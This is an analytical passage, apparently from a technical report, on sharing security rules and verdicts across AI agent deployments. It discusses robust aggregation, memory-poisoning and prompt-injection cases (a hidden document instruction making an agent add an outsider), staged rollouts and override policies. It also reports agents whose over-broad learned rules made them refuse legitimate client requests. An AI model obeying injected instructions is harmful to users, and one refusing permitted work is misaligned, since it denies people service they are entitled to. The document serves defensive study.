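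He and colleagues designed repeated rounds so that all participants would agree. Their guarantee depends on how well the honest participants are connected and how much weight they give to hostile neighbours, not on the number of hostile participants. They also tested two groups joined by a single link, one with images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other with 5 to 9. Nobody was hostile, but the geometric median and the trimmed mean reached only 50% accuracy because they discarded the other group's one report as an outlier. Clipping scaled that report down instead of discarding it, and did about as well as plain averaging.

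The threshold τ is hard to choose. He and colleagues set it from the distances to the closest neighbours and found that small changes made little difference, but *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) argues that the method is very sensitive to τ and that the effect of clipping too little is unknown. A deployment could tie τ to the standard error of its own estimate, as Efron and Morris did with their limit, so that contributors shift the estimate less when the deployment has a long record.

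LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, discard reports instead of shortening them. A site that allows for F hostile neighbours removes the F highest reports above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It removes the lowest reports below its own value in the same way, then averages the remaining reports with its own value. With F = 2, the consultancy drops the reports of +5 and −2.9 and moves to −6.7. With F = 1, it keeps the payroll office's report and moves to −5.4, so it would block every flagged client.

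According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), honest sites that use this rule eventually agree on a value within the range of their starting values if none has more than F hostile neighbours and the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A network is (2F + 1)-robust if, for any two separate groups of sites, at least one group has a member with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) gives an example of a network where two honest groups discard each other's values forever. That would not harm base rates, which should differ between consultancies and payroll offices, but it could stop a warning about a new attack from passing from one group to the other.

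Neither method identifies the liars. They protect a site with a good estimate of its own, and do little for one installed last week.

### Choosing and refreshing the checked cases

A random sample is a poor test when harm is rare. A contributor that calls everything harmless agrees with the consultancy on 99.9% of its cases, and a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no harmful case. The consultancy should add confirmed past attacks and planted ones to the sample, and score contributors separately on harmful and harmless cases. It should also include more of the kinds of cases where the pool's answer could change its decision.

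The number of cases has to grow with the number of contributors. Suppose a contributor passes if it gets at least 15 of 20 cases right. A contributor that guesses at random passes 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 100 such contributors passes is 88%. With 40 cases and a pass mark of 30, that chance falls to about 10%.

Contributors must not be able to recognise the test cases, or a liar will answer those truthfully. Steinhardt and colleagues collect the manager's ratings only after everyone else has answered. A deployment can do the same by waiting until the reports have arrived, then picking recent requests at random and establishing their true status. It can't reuse cases it has revealed as a secret test, because contributors could recognise them.

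Old results can also delay the detection of a contributor that an intruder has just captured. After 50 agreements in a row, the simple test needs 50 disagreements to return to even odds. If the deployment caps the credit at five net agreements, ten disagreements are enough to reach the earlier standard of 59,049 to 1.

### When the deployment's own labels are wrong

Random mistakes in the deployment's labels weaken the test without biasing it:

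| Share of labels that are wrong | How often an honest contributor agrees | Support for "liar" after five disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59,049 to 1 |
| 10% | 82% | about 1,960 to 1 |
| 30% | 66% | 28 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |

A few more checked cases make up for occasional mistakes. The guarantee from Steinhardt and colleagues also holds when the manager's ratings are noisy, as long as they are right on average.

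Systematic mistakes are far more dangerous, because the test then favours contributors who share them. Suppose impostors with lookalike addresses have fooled the consultancy, which recorded their requests as harmless. A contributor that recognises five of these impostors fails the test at 59,049 to 1, while one that misses them passes. The same happens if the consultancy takes its labels from the model that also produces the pool's verdicts. An attacker can also cause such mistakes, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons its reference set. They suggest having employees create and label the examples by hand, and giving more influence to the most trusted examples.

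The consultancy's most trusted label would come from telephoning the client on a number it already had. If several unrelated contributors fail on the same case, the consultancy should make that call before lowering their scores. Their votes are a good reason to recheck the label but shouldn't change it, since the contributors may all be lying.

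## Turning one deployment's incident into a rule for all

A telephone call can settle whether a case was harmful, but not which feature made it harmful. In the workspace attack, a hidden instruction led an agent to add an outsider to a private channel. That case fits both "never add outsiders to private channels" and "never add people because a document asks for it", so we can't tell from it alone which rule is correct.

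The choice matters a great deal at the consultancy. Suppose that 95 of the 100 harmful requests in every 100,000 come from something the agent read. So do 50 of the 99,900 genuine ones, perhaps because a project brief lists the client's staff. With a loss of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 | 400 |
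| Block if the instruction came from a document | 50 | 5 | 70 |
| Block every request to add an outsider | 99,900 | 0 | 99,900 |

Harmful requests are about 1,900 times as likely as genuine ones to involve an instruction from a document. Every request of this kind adds an outsider, so that feature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish harmful requests from genuine ones. The broad rule is nevertheless based on the added outsider and ignores whether the instruction came from a document.

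If the attacked site never works with outsiders, an overly broad rule does no harm there and even stops a few more attacks, so the site's operators may never notice the mistake. The harm appears only when the pool sends the rule to other sites that do work with outsiders.

### How the condition gets lost

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes how SED, the defence in that experiment, writes its rules. After each episode, a model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another step turns the episode into a rule with a name, a description, a scope, signs to look for, responses and a note on the harm. The missing condition would naturally go in the scope. But SED stores only harmful episodes, so its memory has no harmless cases to show that a scope is too wide. SED also writes more general rules to cover groups of related ones, and can give the agent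 both the general and the specific rules.

Generalising is useful because a general rule can catch a variant of the attack that no specific rule covers, but it is hard to choose what to generalise. A rule about "instructions in any document, email or web page" is broader than one about "instructions in this document", and it still does not apply to the project manager's own requests.

When one deployment's incident becomes a shared rule, the doubts in the original report can be lost along with the conditions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents sometimes recorded a user's claim with more confidence than the user had expressed. In a shared pool of verdicts, "one site saw this once" could become "this is harmful" in the same way.

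### One attack, ten damaged runs

The drop from 50 completed requests to 18 that Noor and Jiang measured was spread across all ten runs. They gave the agent, a Nemotron model, five legitimate requests in each run, and it refused at least one every time. Both versions of SED they compared had learned from one ordinary attack, so the membership attack alone explains the difference. SED still blocked the original attack every time, so a designer who counted only successful attacks would have missed the drop.

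Average task success can hide the problem too. Le and colleagues tested SED on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, and measured 89.7% success on ordinary tasks both with and without it. A rule that blocks one kind of request may barely change an average like this and still stop most of a consultancy's client work.

Repeating the harmful episode did not broaden the rule further. As the agent handled harmless tasks afterward, its success rate on legitimate requests recovered only to roughly 60–65%, and it still had trouble with requests to add several people at once. Noor and Jiang never saw SED delete the rule.

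The same thing can happen without an attacker, because each false alarm by SED's own judge can also produce a restrictive rule.

Protecting the memory against tampering would not have helped, because SED learned the rule from a real attack in the normal way. Noor and Jiang also tried five ways to corrupt SED's judge, rules, retrieval or organisation directly, and all five failed.

The study covers only one defence and mainly one kind of task in one simulated workspace, with a single model doing all the judging and rule-writing. With a second agent, gpt-oss-120b, the effect was weaker and more variable because SED sometimes wrote a narrow rule. The attack works only on agents that fall for the hidden instruction. Agents that are harder to fool will produce fewer such incidents, but the judge's own false alarms can still become rules.

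### True cases that teach the wrong lesson

Agents that learn from experience make this mistake outside security too. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, gave agents ten cases in each subject. Each case had a solution that was correct in unusual circumstances but rarely worked elsewhere, and the agents drew general rules from these cases. After learning from ordinary experience, an agent based on GPT-4o answered 91% of maths questions and 87% of medical questions correctly. After learning from the misleading cases, it answered 40% and 43% correctly. A newer model, GPT-5.4, running on OpenClaw, fell from 99% to 29% in maths and from 93% to 69% in medicine.

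When the agents used tools, they still finished most tasks but took more than twice as many steps. One learned to check the weather before booking any travel, and did so even for an indoor business meeting. In the tool tasks, the misleading rules still took effect 72% of the time after 50 further harmless queries.

An auditor that looked for false or harmful content was a weak defence, because the cases contained nothing false. It reduced the attack's success in maths from 59% to 40%, while it cut four other attacks to below 15%. Checking whether the lesson held elsewhere worked better:

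| Before the agent adopts a rule | Maths | Medicine | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| It looks up a wider range of cases | 37% | 27% | 46% |
| Independent agents cross-examine the lesson | 29% | 21% | 31% |

Cross-examination did best, but agents in a pool should record their own answers first, since judges tend to follow their peers. Keeping the original cases instead of summarising them into a rule reduced the attack's success rate in maths to 47% of tasks. A pool should therefore attach the original case to any rule it publishes, though this helps only somewhat.

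Wang and colleagues designed their cases to mislead, and the effect was much smaller when they mixed in ordinary ones. Honest incident reports should do less damage, but a pool of only harmful incidents has no ordinary cases to reduce the effect. Classifiers that developers quickly retrain on examples of a new attack have a similar weakness, because poisoned examples can make them flag harmless requests.

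### Pairing each harmful case with a harmless one

Membrane, which Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, built to reduce wrongful refusals, adds the missing harmless cases:

1. Take a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it.
2. Have the guard, the model that decides what to block, judge both. The result is a miss, a false alarm or two correct verdicts.
3. A model decides whether to create, change or delete a memory entry, or to leave the memory alone.
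4. A model writes the entry in two parts, with the conditions that justify blocking in one and the similar requests that the guard must allow in the other.
5. Ordinary code rejects entries that are malformed or duplicate existing ones.

For the workspace attack, the blocking part of the rule would describe a membership change that comes from a document, and the other part would describe a project manager directly asking to add a client.

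The harmless half of the criteria made a large difference on AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for agents. The full system refused 6.3% of harmless requests and let 25.9% of harmful ones through. Without the two-part criteria, it let fewer harmful requests through (19.4%) but refused far more harmless ones (20.5%). Under the usual weighting of the two kinds of error, the two-part version is better unless more than about 35% of requests are harmful.

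Membrane sorts its entries by the attacker's strategy, not by topic. Entries learned from one type of attack kept 87% to 88% of their F1 score against other types. A rule can therefore cover many ways of delivering an attack while still blocking only a narrow set of requests.

The earlier poisoning figures for Membrane come from two separate tests, one in which the attacker wanted harmless requests refused and one in which the attacker wanted harmful requests accepted. Choi and colleagues also tested an attacker who could write entries straight into the memory. With poisoned entries at the same 20% rate, wrongful refusals reached 32.1%, while successful attacks stayed at or below 2.5%. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight brought wrongful refusals back to 10.8%, the level without poisoning. An attacker who also knows the guard's prompt might do more damage, but they did not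 test this.

In these experiments, the harmless counterparts came from a benchmark or from the researchers. A single deployed agent would have to invent them, but a pool can get them from its members. The consultancy has thousands of genuine client invitations on file, which the attacked site lacked.

### Testing a rule on legitimate requests

Noor and Jiang tried another repair, which checks each proposed rule before SED stores it:

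1. A model reads the rule and the attack, then writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action, such as adding one person, adding several or inviting somebody from outside.
2. A program checks whether the rule covers adding or inviting people without any condition on where the request came from. A model also checks whether the rule would block the eight requests.
3. If either check finds the rule too broad, the rule writer narrows it and the checks run again. This can happen twice.
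4. SED stores a narrowed rule if it passes and still detects the original attack. If no version passes, SED stores the narrowest one that detects the attack, and logs the case.

Of the 25 rules that SED proposed in ten runs, 15 already had the right condition. The procedure narrowed nine of the other ten and left one broad. The next table shows the share of legitimate requests that each agent completed. The original attack failed in all of these versions.

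| Version of SED after the attack | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 52% | 44% |
| Matched harmless example, as in Membrane | 82% | 72% |
| Broadness test | 88% | 60% |

Neither repair is clearly better, since each did better on one of the two agents and the difference on Nemotron could be chance. The broadness test doesn't require anyone to supply an example. It also succeeded in eight of ten runs on requests to add several people, compared with three for the matched example.

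Some refusals remained even when the rule contained the right exception, because the agent applied it too cautiously. As well as reading the rule, a designer should therefore install it in an agent, send that agent legitimate requests and count how many it refuses.

A pool should also change the last step. SED protects one agent, so its only options are a rule that is too broad or no rule at all. A pool can keep a broad rule at the attacked site, where it may do little harm, without publishing it to other deployments.

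A test on eight legitimate requests is enough to catch a rule that blocks nearly everything, but it can easily miss one that blocks fewer. A rule that blocks none of eight random legitimate requests could still block up to 31% of all such requests (at 95% confidence). At the consultancy, allowing everything loses 400, which is the most any rule can save, so a rule that blocks more than 0.4% of legitimate requests does more harm than good even if it stops every attack. Ruling out a block rate that high takes about 750 legitimate requests with none blocked. The pool can send sites the proposed rule, and each can run it on its own checked cases and return only the counts, without handing over its records.

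### Two failures of central updates

Google made an extreme version of this mistake on January 31, 2009. It kept a list of web addresses known to install malicious software and marked them in search results with the warning "This site may harm your computer". That morning someone added "/" to the list, and "/" matched every address. For up to 40 minutes, users saw the warning on almost every result.

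The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error!?* (2009) reprints a statement in which Google credits the staggered release of updates with limiting the problem to about 40 minutes for any one user. The times it gives suggest that staggering did little to limit how many users the error reached. The warnings began to appear between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m. and began to disappear between 7:10 and 7:25, so the error reached everyone within 13 minutes, while the first corrections took 43 minutes to arrive. Staging protects later sites only if each stage lasts longer than it takes to notice a fault and stop the release. Google also seemed to blame StopBadware, a non-profit it worked with, in its first statement, but Computerworld's *Human error caused Google search bug* reported that the mistake was Google's own. A record of who added each entry would help a pool avoid blaming the wrong contributor.

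CrowdStrike's failure on July 19, 2024 was a crash rather than a false alarm, but it also came from a centrally distributed security rule. The company's software detects attacks on customers' computers, and the company sends it new rules as threats appear. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Windows computers that received the rule in those 78 minutes crashed.

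CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the tests missed the fault. Rules of this type had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. All the tests, and the four rules of this type already in use, accepted anything in the last field, so the software never looked for the missing value. The new rule required a specific value there, which made the software try to read memory beyond the end of its list. The program that checked new rules was also written as if there were 21 values. The success of the four earlier rules was no evidence about a condition that none of them had used. A pool could make the same error if it accepted a new kind of rule because simpler ones had worked.

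CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It did not do this for its detection rules, which it treated as routine data. After the incident, it introduced trial releases for the rules, with a waiting period before each wider group of customers, and gave customers more control over when they receive updates.

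Withdrawal also worked better for Google than for CrowdStrike. Google's warnings disappeared once the corrected list arrived. CrowdStrike's withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the rule but did not repair those that had crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online. In a pool, a faulty rule that stops an agent from fetching updates would be similarly hard to withdraw, so the channel for withdrawals should not depend on the agent.

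### Trial sites

A trial finds a fault only if the fault can occur at one of its sites. If ten of 100 deployments are consultancies, five randomly chosen trial sites have a 58% chance of including none of them. The trial should instead include at least one site of each type.

The trial also needs enough relevant requests. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) discusses a Google Cloud outage in June 2025. Google had released new code region by region and seen no problem, because the faulty part ran only after a particular policy change, which came two weeks later. A trial should therefore end after a set number of relevant requests rather than a set number of hours.

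Whoever runs a staged release also has to know when to stop it. The Register's *Google's crash canaries' muted chirping led to load balancer brownout* (2016) describes a Google failure in which the trial site produced a warning too vague for the engineer on duty to halt the release. Later alerts stopped it partway, and releasing in stages limited the damage. A pool can set a precise limit in advance. With the usual 20% threshold for blocking, the pool should stop the release if fewer than one in five blocked requests prove harmful.

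Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, recommend trials for all changes at Google, even those that seem safe. They cite a small configuration change that disabled YouTube for 13 minutes. They also recommend that every risky release have a "Big Red Button", a simple way to reverse it. One engineer avoided a major outage only by unplugging a desktop computer before a change could spread. They advise testing recovery methods before an emergency.

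### Scope, expiry and withdrawal

Each published rule should state what it blocks, under which condition and at which types of site. It should also name the incident behind it, give the results of its tests and carry an expiry date. For example, the pool might publish this rule:

- **Action:** hold a request to add an outsider to a private channel if the instruction came from content that the agent read.
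- **Basis:** one first-hand incident, with the case attached.
- **Tests:** no wrongful holds among 750 genuine requests at consultancies and payroll offices.
- **Expiry:** 14 days, unless a new first-hand incident renews it.

Without an expiry date, a bad rule tends to stay in force. Once an agent refuses a client, the site may never check whether the client was genuine, so it collects no evidence against the rule. SED makes this worse by not storing refused requests. An attacker could wait for a rule to expire, but sites can keep logging matching requests after they stop blocking them, and can reinstate the rule after a new incident. A rule about one stolen account can have a much later expiry date than a rule about a whole kind of request, because it affects few genuine users.

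Withdrawing a rule also means finding what came from it. Lin and colleagues note that deleted entries can survive in summaries, indexes and shared copies. They describe a study in which agents learned new skills from earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing their descendants as well recovered more, but not all. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) therefore argues for testing a skill before an agent adopts it.

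Deleting everything derived from a withdrawn source can destroy a lot of useful material. Lin and colleagues describe a system, LinEra, that does this. When each stored memory summarised a whole session, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of the memories. When each summarised only four turns, it erased 3.8%. A pool that writes small rules, each based on a few identified incidents, can withdraw one rule without losing many others.

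Rules can also overlap. *R$^2$Orch* (2026) gives the example of two skills that each solve the same task. The task is still solvable after removing either skill, but not after removing both. Similarly, if two rules stop the same attack, testing the removal of each one separately could make both look unnecessary. The pool should withdraw one rule and test again before withdrawing the other.

### When an attack is under way

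All of this takes time, and attackers adapt quickly. Le and colleagues tested an attacker that revised its prompts in response to the defence. The attacker succeeded in 50% of cases against an unprotected model. Two defences that did not learn from the attacks lowered that rate to 40% and 35%, while SED lowered it to 8%.

However, learning during an attack can increase wrongful refusals. When Choi and colleagues exposed Membrane to types of attack it had not seen before and let it learn as requests arrived, wrongful refusals rose in 11 of 12 tests. In the test with the largest gain, successful attacks fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while wrongful refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. Under the usual weighting of the two errors, that trade-off is worthwhile only if more than about 7% of requests are harmful. The consultancy and the payroll office are both normally below that level, but either could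 exceed it during an attack. The same rule may therefore be right for a few days and wrong afterwards, which is another reason for short expiry dates.

Whether to wait for a trial depends on how likely the rule is to be too broad. Suppose the attack reaches a new deployment every six hours and a trial takes a day. Waiting then allows four more misses, a loss of 16. Suppose also that ten consultancies each receive 50 genuine requests a day, and that an over-broad rule affects all of them until the pool withdraws it a day later. In Noor and Jiang's experiment, 10 of the 25 proposed rules were too broad before the broadness test and one was afterwards. If holding a request for a phone call costs a tenth as much as wrongly blocking it, the expected losses on the first day are:

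| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Wait for the trial | 16 |
| Publish an untested rule that blocks | 200 |
| Publish an untested rule that holds | 20 |
| Publish a tested rule that blocks | 20 |
| Publish a tested rule that holds | 2 |

In this example, the pool should run the automatic test, then immediately publish the rule as a temporary hold and start the trial. It can wait for the trial's results before blocking. If a miss were more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm, even blocking with an untested rule would be better than waiting. Walcer and colleagues similarly advise matching the risk of a remedy to the severity of an outage, and say engineers may bypass standard procedures when everything is already broken.

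Rules about single objects, such as one account or one file, are usually safe to send out immediately because they match few genuine requests. But Google's list also consisted of individual addresses until someone added "/", which matched every address. Before any release, however urgent, the pool should count how many recent requests the new entry would have matched, which takes seconds.

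## Deciding which verdict prevails

Some deployments will disagree with a shared rule even if the pool tests it, publishes it in stages and gives it an expiry date. Whether they should be free to override it depends partly on whether the local or the shared verdict is right more often. But even if both are equally accurate, allowing overrides affects how many deployments fail together.

### A hundred sites with the same error rate

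Suppose an attack reaches 100 deployments. They could all follow one shared verdict, which has a 2% chance of missing the attack, or each could follow its own verdict, which has an independent 2% chance of missing it.

| | One shared verdict | 100 independent local verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sites exposed, on average | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one site misses the attack | 2% | 87% |
| Chance that at least six sites miss it | 2% | 1.5% |
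| Chance that more than half miss it | 2% | Practically zero |

If harm stays at the site where it occurs, the average damage is the same under shared and local verdicts. A shared verdict exposes no sites 98% of the time and all 100 sites 2% of the time, while local verdicts almost always expose at most five. A vendor that could survive a few incidents but not 100 at once should prefer local verdicts.

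The shared verdict is much safer if a single lapse harms everyone, for example because all the sites hold the same secret key and an attacker needs only one of them to reveal it. Reducing the risk under local verdicts from 87% to 2% would require each one to miss only 0.02% of attacks instead of 2%. These figures assume that the attacker can try every site. With access to ten sites, the risk under local verdicts is 18%, and with access to one it is 2%, the same as under the shared verdict.

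Local verdicts are safer if the attacker has to get past many sites. An attacker who wants to control most of the reports in the pool, for instance, has to get past more than half of the sites. In this example, local verdicts are already safer once the attacker needs six.

The shared verdict's 2% failure rate applies to one attempt. If an attacker can reword the attack 100 times, and each version independently has a 2% chance of succeeding, the shared verdict also fails 87% of the time. The successful version then works at every site. The attacker may be able to rent a deployment and search for that version there without alerting anyone else. A pool that imposes a shared verdict should therefore watch for series of similar failed requests, including series spread over several sites, which no single site could notice.

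### Sites that run the same model

The sites' errors are unlikely to be independent if they all run the same model. In a simple version of this problem, some attacks fool every site, and the sites err independently on the rest. Each site still misses 2% of attacks overall. The next table uses the correlations reported earlier for six different models and for copies of one model.

| Correlation between the sites' errors | At least one site misses | More than half miss |
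|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 87% | Practically zero |
| 0.33 (different models) | 74% | 0.7% |
| 0.91 (copies of one model) | 18% | 1.8% |
| 1 (same as a shared verdict) | 2% | 2% |

When the deployments run copies of one model, local freedom has most of the disadvantages of both policies. The chance that a single lapse harms everyone is nine times as high as under a shared verdict, while the chance of a mass failure is only a tenth lower. The two correlations come from false alarms and numerical estimates, so the figures for missed attacks could be quite different, but the direction should be the same.

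A second run of the same model is therefore a poor reason to override the pool, and evidence that the pool didn't have is a better one.

### Weakest links and free riders

So far this section has treated error rates as fixed, but they also depend on how much effort each site puts into checking. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, analyses three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1983. In a total-effort system, security depends on the sum of everybody's efforts, as when many people build a city wall together. In a weakest-link system, it depends on the smallest effort, as when the lowest point of a wall determines how well it protects the city. In a best-shot system, it depends on the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

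Each participant i chooses an effort xᵢ to maximise

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

where P is the probability that the system stays secure, vᵢ is what that security is worth to the participant and cᵢ is the cost of a unit of effort. F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts.

Suppose P = 1 − e^(−F), security is worth 10 to each site, and effort costs 1 per unit. A site on its own would stop at 90% security, because further effort would cost more than it gained. With 100 such sites in a total-effort system, security is still 90%, although 99.9% would be best for the group. Each site counts only its own benefit and can rely on the others' work. If costs or benefits differ between sites, the site with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work.

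In a weakest-link system, the site with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for every site. If effort costs 5 at one site, that site stops at 50% and the other 99 have no reason to do more, though the best level for the group would be about 90%. Varian shows that adding participants with varied costs makes total-effort systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less reliable. In the weakest-link case, a minimum standard of care works, with liability only for sites that fall below it, whereas making a careless site pay for the damage is not enough.

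A fleet can contain all three cases. Investigating new attacks is often a best-shot problem, since one site that recognises an attack can warn the rest, so the pool should pass a lone dissenting report on to every other site. Protecting a shared key is a weakest-link problem, so a site should have to meet a minimum standard of checking before it may override a "harmful" verdict.

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003) explains how carelessness can spread. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Since a plane can be destroyed only once, screening is worth less to an airline when its partners are careless. Suppose a check costs a site 80 and prevents an expected loss of 100, but each careless neighbour has a 10% chance of causing the same loss anyway. With two careless neighbours, the check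 is worth 81, so the site still performs it. With three, it is worth about 73, so the site stops. Conversely, persuading a few sites to check may make checking worthwhile for the rest. This doesn't apply if losses add up, because the check then prevents the same loss whatever the neighbours do.

Harm to other sites also changes the threshold for blocking. In the running example, the consultancy should allow a flagged request because its 8.7% chance of being harmful is below the 20% threshold. If one miss in ten also exposes the other 99 sites, with a loss of 4 at each, the average loss from a miss rises from 4 to 43.6 and the threshold falls to 2.2%. The request should then be blocked if losses across the whole pool count, although the consultancy would still be right to allow it if only its own losses counted. If the vendor can estimate the harm to other sites, it can add that to each site's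 loss from a miss and still leave the decision to the site.

### The unilateralist's curse

Sites can also act too readily even when they all care about the whole network. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. One example is Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, so the damage would occur if any one of them underestimated it and acted.

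In their model, N agents each estimate the value of an action. If the action is in fact harmful, and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that somebody takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 2% and N = 100, the chance of a mistake is 87%, as in the first example. Mistakes can be this likely to accumulate even when the agents are unbiased. If their errors are normally distributed and the action's true value is one standard deviation below zero, each agent is wrong 16% of the time, and with four agents the chance of a mistake is about 50%.

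The model has several premises, and AI deployments don't always satisfy them:

- **Everyone acts for the common good.** This is plausible within one vendor's fleet. It fails for captured deployments, which will ignore any rule about deferring to the group.
- **The action has the same value whoever takes it.** This holds for revealing a shared key. It fails for adding a client to a channel, which is useful at the consultancy and suspicious at the payroll office.
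- **Errors are independent.** Copies of one model violate this premise, which reduces the curse. In the earlier example the risk falls from 87% to 18%.
- **One agent can act alone.** This fails if the system requires a second approval, or if harm occurs only when many sites make the same mistake.

The second premise excludes most conflicts over a kind of request. If the harm stays at the consultancy and its clients really are different, its disagreement with the pool isn't a sign of overconfidence.

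Where the premises do hold, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents become less willing to act alone, just enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. They describe three ways to do this. Agents can share their evidence and reasoning, although this may be slow and may not end the disagreement. They can instead raise their own thresholds for acting. If true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. Or agents can let an existing institution, a majority or even the tallest member of the group decide.

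Letting one member decide removes the unilateralist's curse, even if the group simply picks its tallest member, because only one person's errors matter. A shared verdict from a single judge works the same way, but leaves a 2% risk that the judge is wrong. A majority vote among 100 independent sites would almost never miss an attack. But if the sites all ran copies of one model, the vote would still miss 1.8% of attacks, so it would offer little advantage over a single judge.

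Who should vote is less obvious. Bostrom and colleagues mention that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who gave up the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. A fleet could make this mistake by polling only the deployments that still have a tool for inviting outsiders, after the more cautious ones have removed it. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result. In a pool, a site that reserves the right to override a verdict would then have no vote on it.

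The main objection to the principle is that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably disagreed with leaking them. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that a vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, punishment and habit already discourage independent action, so another reason to conform would mostly obstruct progress.

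This objection has some force for AI judges, since several in earlier experiments abandoned correct verdicts after seeing their peers disagree. A reader commenting on the same essay adds that a majority is weak evidence when all its members take their opinion from one guru, and copies of one model have the same problem. But the reader recommends forming opinions independently and acting together, and Bostrom and colleagues likewise ask people to defer in what they do while continuing to think for themselves. Storing each local verdict before the site sees the shared one lets a pool act together while keeping a record of independent judgments.

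### Stricter but never laxer

A common compromise lets a site overrule the pool only to block something the pool allows. The rule is simple to enforce, and it protects sites from an attacker who gets a hostile account marked harmless in the pool.

If harm stays local and errors are independent, this rule greatly reduces misses. An attack has to get past both verdicts, so the average number of exposed sites falls from 2 in 100 to 0.04 in 100. The rule helps much less when one lapse harms everyone. When the shared verdict misses an attack, there is an 87% chance that at least one site misses it too, so the total risk falls only from 2% to 1.7%.

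The rule also adds together the false alarms from both verdicts. Suppose each verdict misses 2% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones, with independent errors. The next table gives the losses per 100,000 requests, counting 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss.

| Rule | Consultancy (1 in 1,000 harmful) | Payroll office (1 in 20 harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one verdict | 108 | 495 |
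| Block if either verdict is "harmful" (stricter only) | 200 | 198 |
| Block only if both are "harmful" (laxer only) | 16 | 792 |

The stricter-only rule more than halves the payroll office's losses but nearly doubles the consultancy's. The consultancy would do best under the opposite rule, which lets a site be laxer than the pool but not stricter. Correlated errors would shrink all these differences. If misses were far more harmful or spread to other sites, the stricter-only rule could be best for the consultancy too.

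False alarms accumulate further when a task passes through several deployments. If each of ten deployments wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate tasks, nearly 10% of those tasks fail. Bostrom and colleagues include such cases in the unilateralist's curse, because an action that needs every member's cooperation fails if one member wrongly objects. They compare this to a veto in the UN Security Council. The stricter-only rule gives every deployment such a veto over shared work.

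The rule also assumes that refusing is the safe choice. Suppose an attacker tricks one site's agent into removing all the administrators from a workspace, and the pool responds by blocking the removal of administrators everywhere. At another site, an intruder then takes over an administrator's account. The safe action there is to remove that account at once, but the stricter-only rule forbids it, so the intruder keeps access for as long as the block remains. In medicine, too, withholding a drug can be as dangerous as giving the wrong one, so neither choice is the stricter one.

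Finally, the rule gives sites no protection against a pool that wrongly blocks too much. A faulty entry like Google's "/" would stop work everywhere until the pool corrected it, and an intruder who took control of the pool could do the same on purpose.

A designer can keep the one-way rule for harms that spread from a single lapse and allow laxer overrides elsewhere under some conditions:

- The site names evidence that the pool lacked, such as a confirmed telephone number or a count of checked cases.
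- The override covers one case or one narrow kind of request.
- It expires, and the site reports it to the pool together with the eventual outcome.
- A judge that has no stake in finishing the task approves it.

### A table for deciding

The next table combines these considerations. "Trusted" means that the pool has done well on the site's checked cases and its reports come from many independent sources.

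| Where harm goes | Pool trusted | Pool in doubt | During review, if the action can be undone | During review, if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at the site | Local verdict on a kind of request, shared verdict on a single account or file | Local verdict | Follow the local verdict on a kind of request, hold requests from a reported account | Hold until someone at the site confirms |
| One lapse harms everyone, and the attacker can try every site | Block if either verdict is "harmful" | Same, but a person outside the pool can lift the block | Allow only a limited version that can't spread | Hold at every site |
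| One lapse harms everyone, but the attacker can reach only one site | Whichever verdict has the better record there | Local verdict, with harm to others counted in its costs | Allow with limited access | Hold at that site |
| Harm requires most sites to fail | Local verdicts, preferably from different models | Local verdicts | Each site follows its own | Let a few sites act first |
| Refusing also does harm | Whichever choice has the lower expected loss | Local estimate of that loss | Take the option that is easier to reverse | A person decides at once, with an agreed default if nobody answers |

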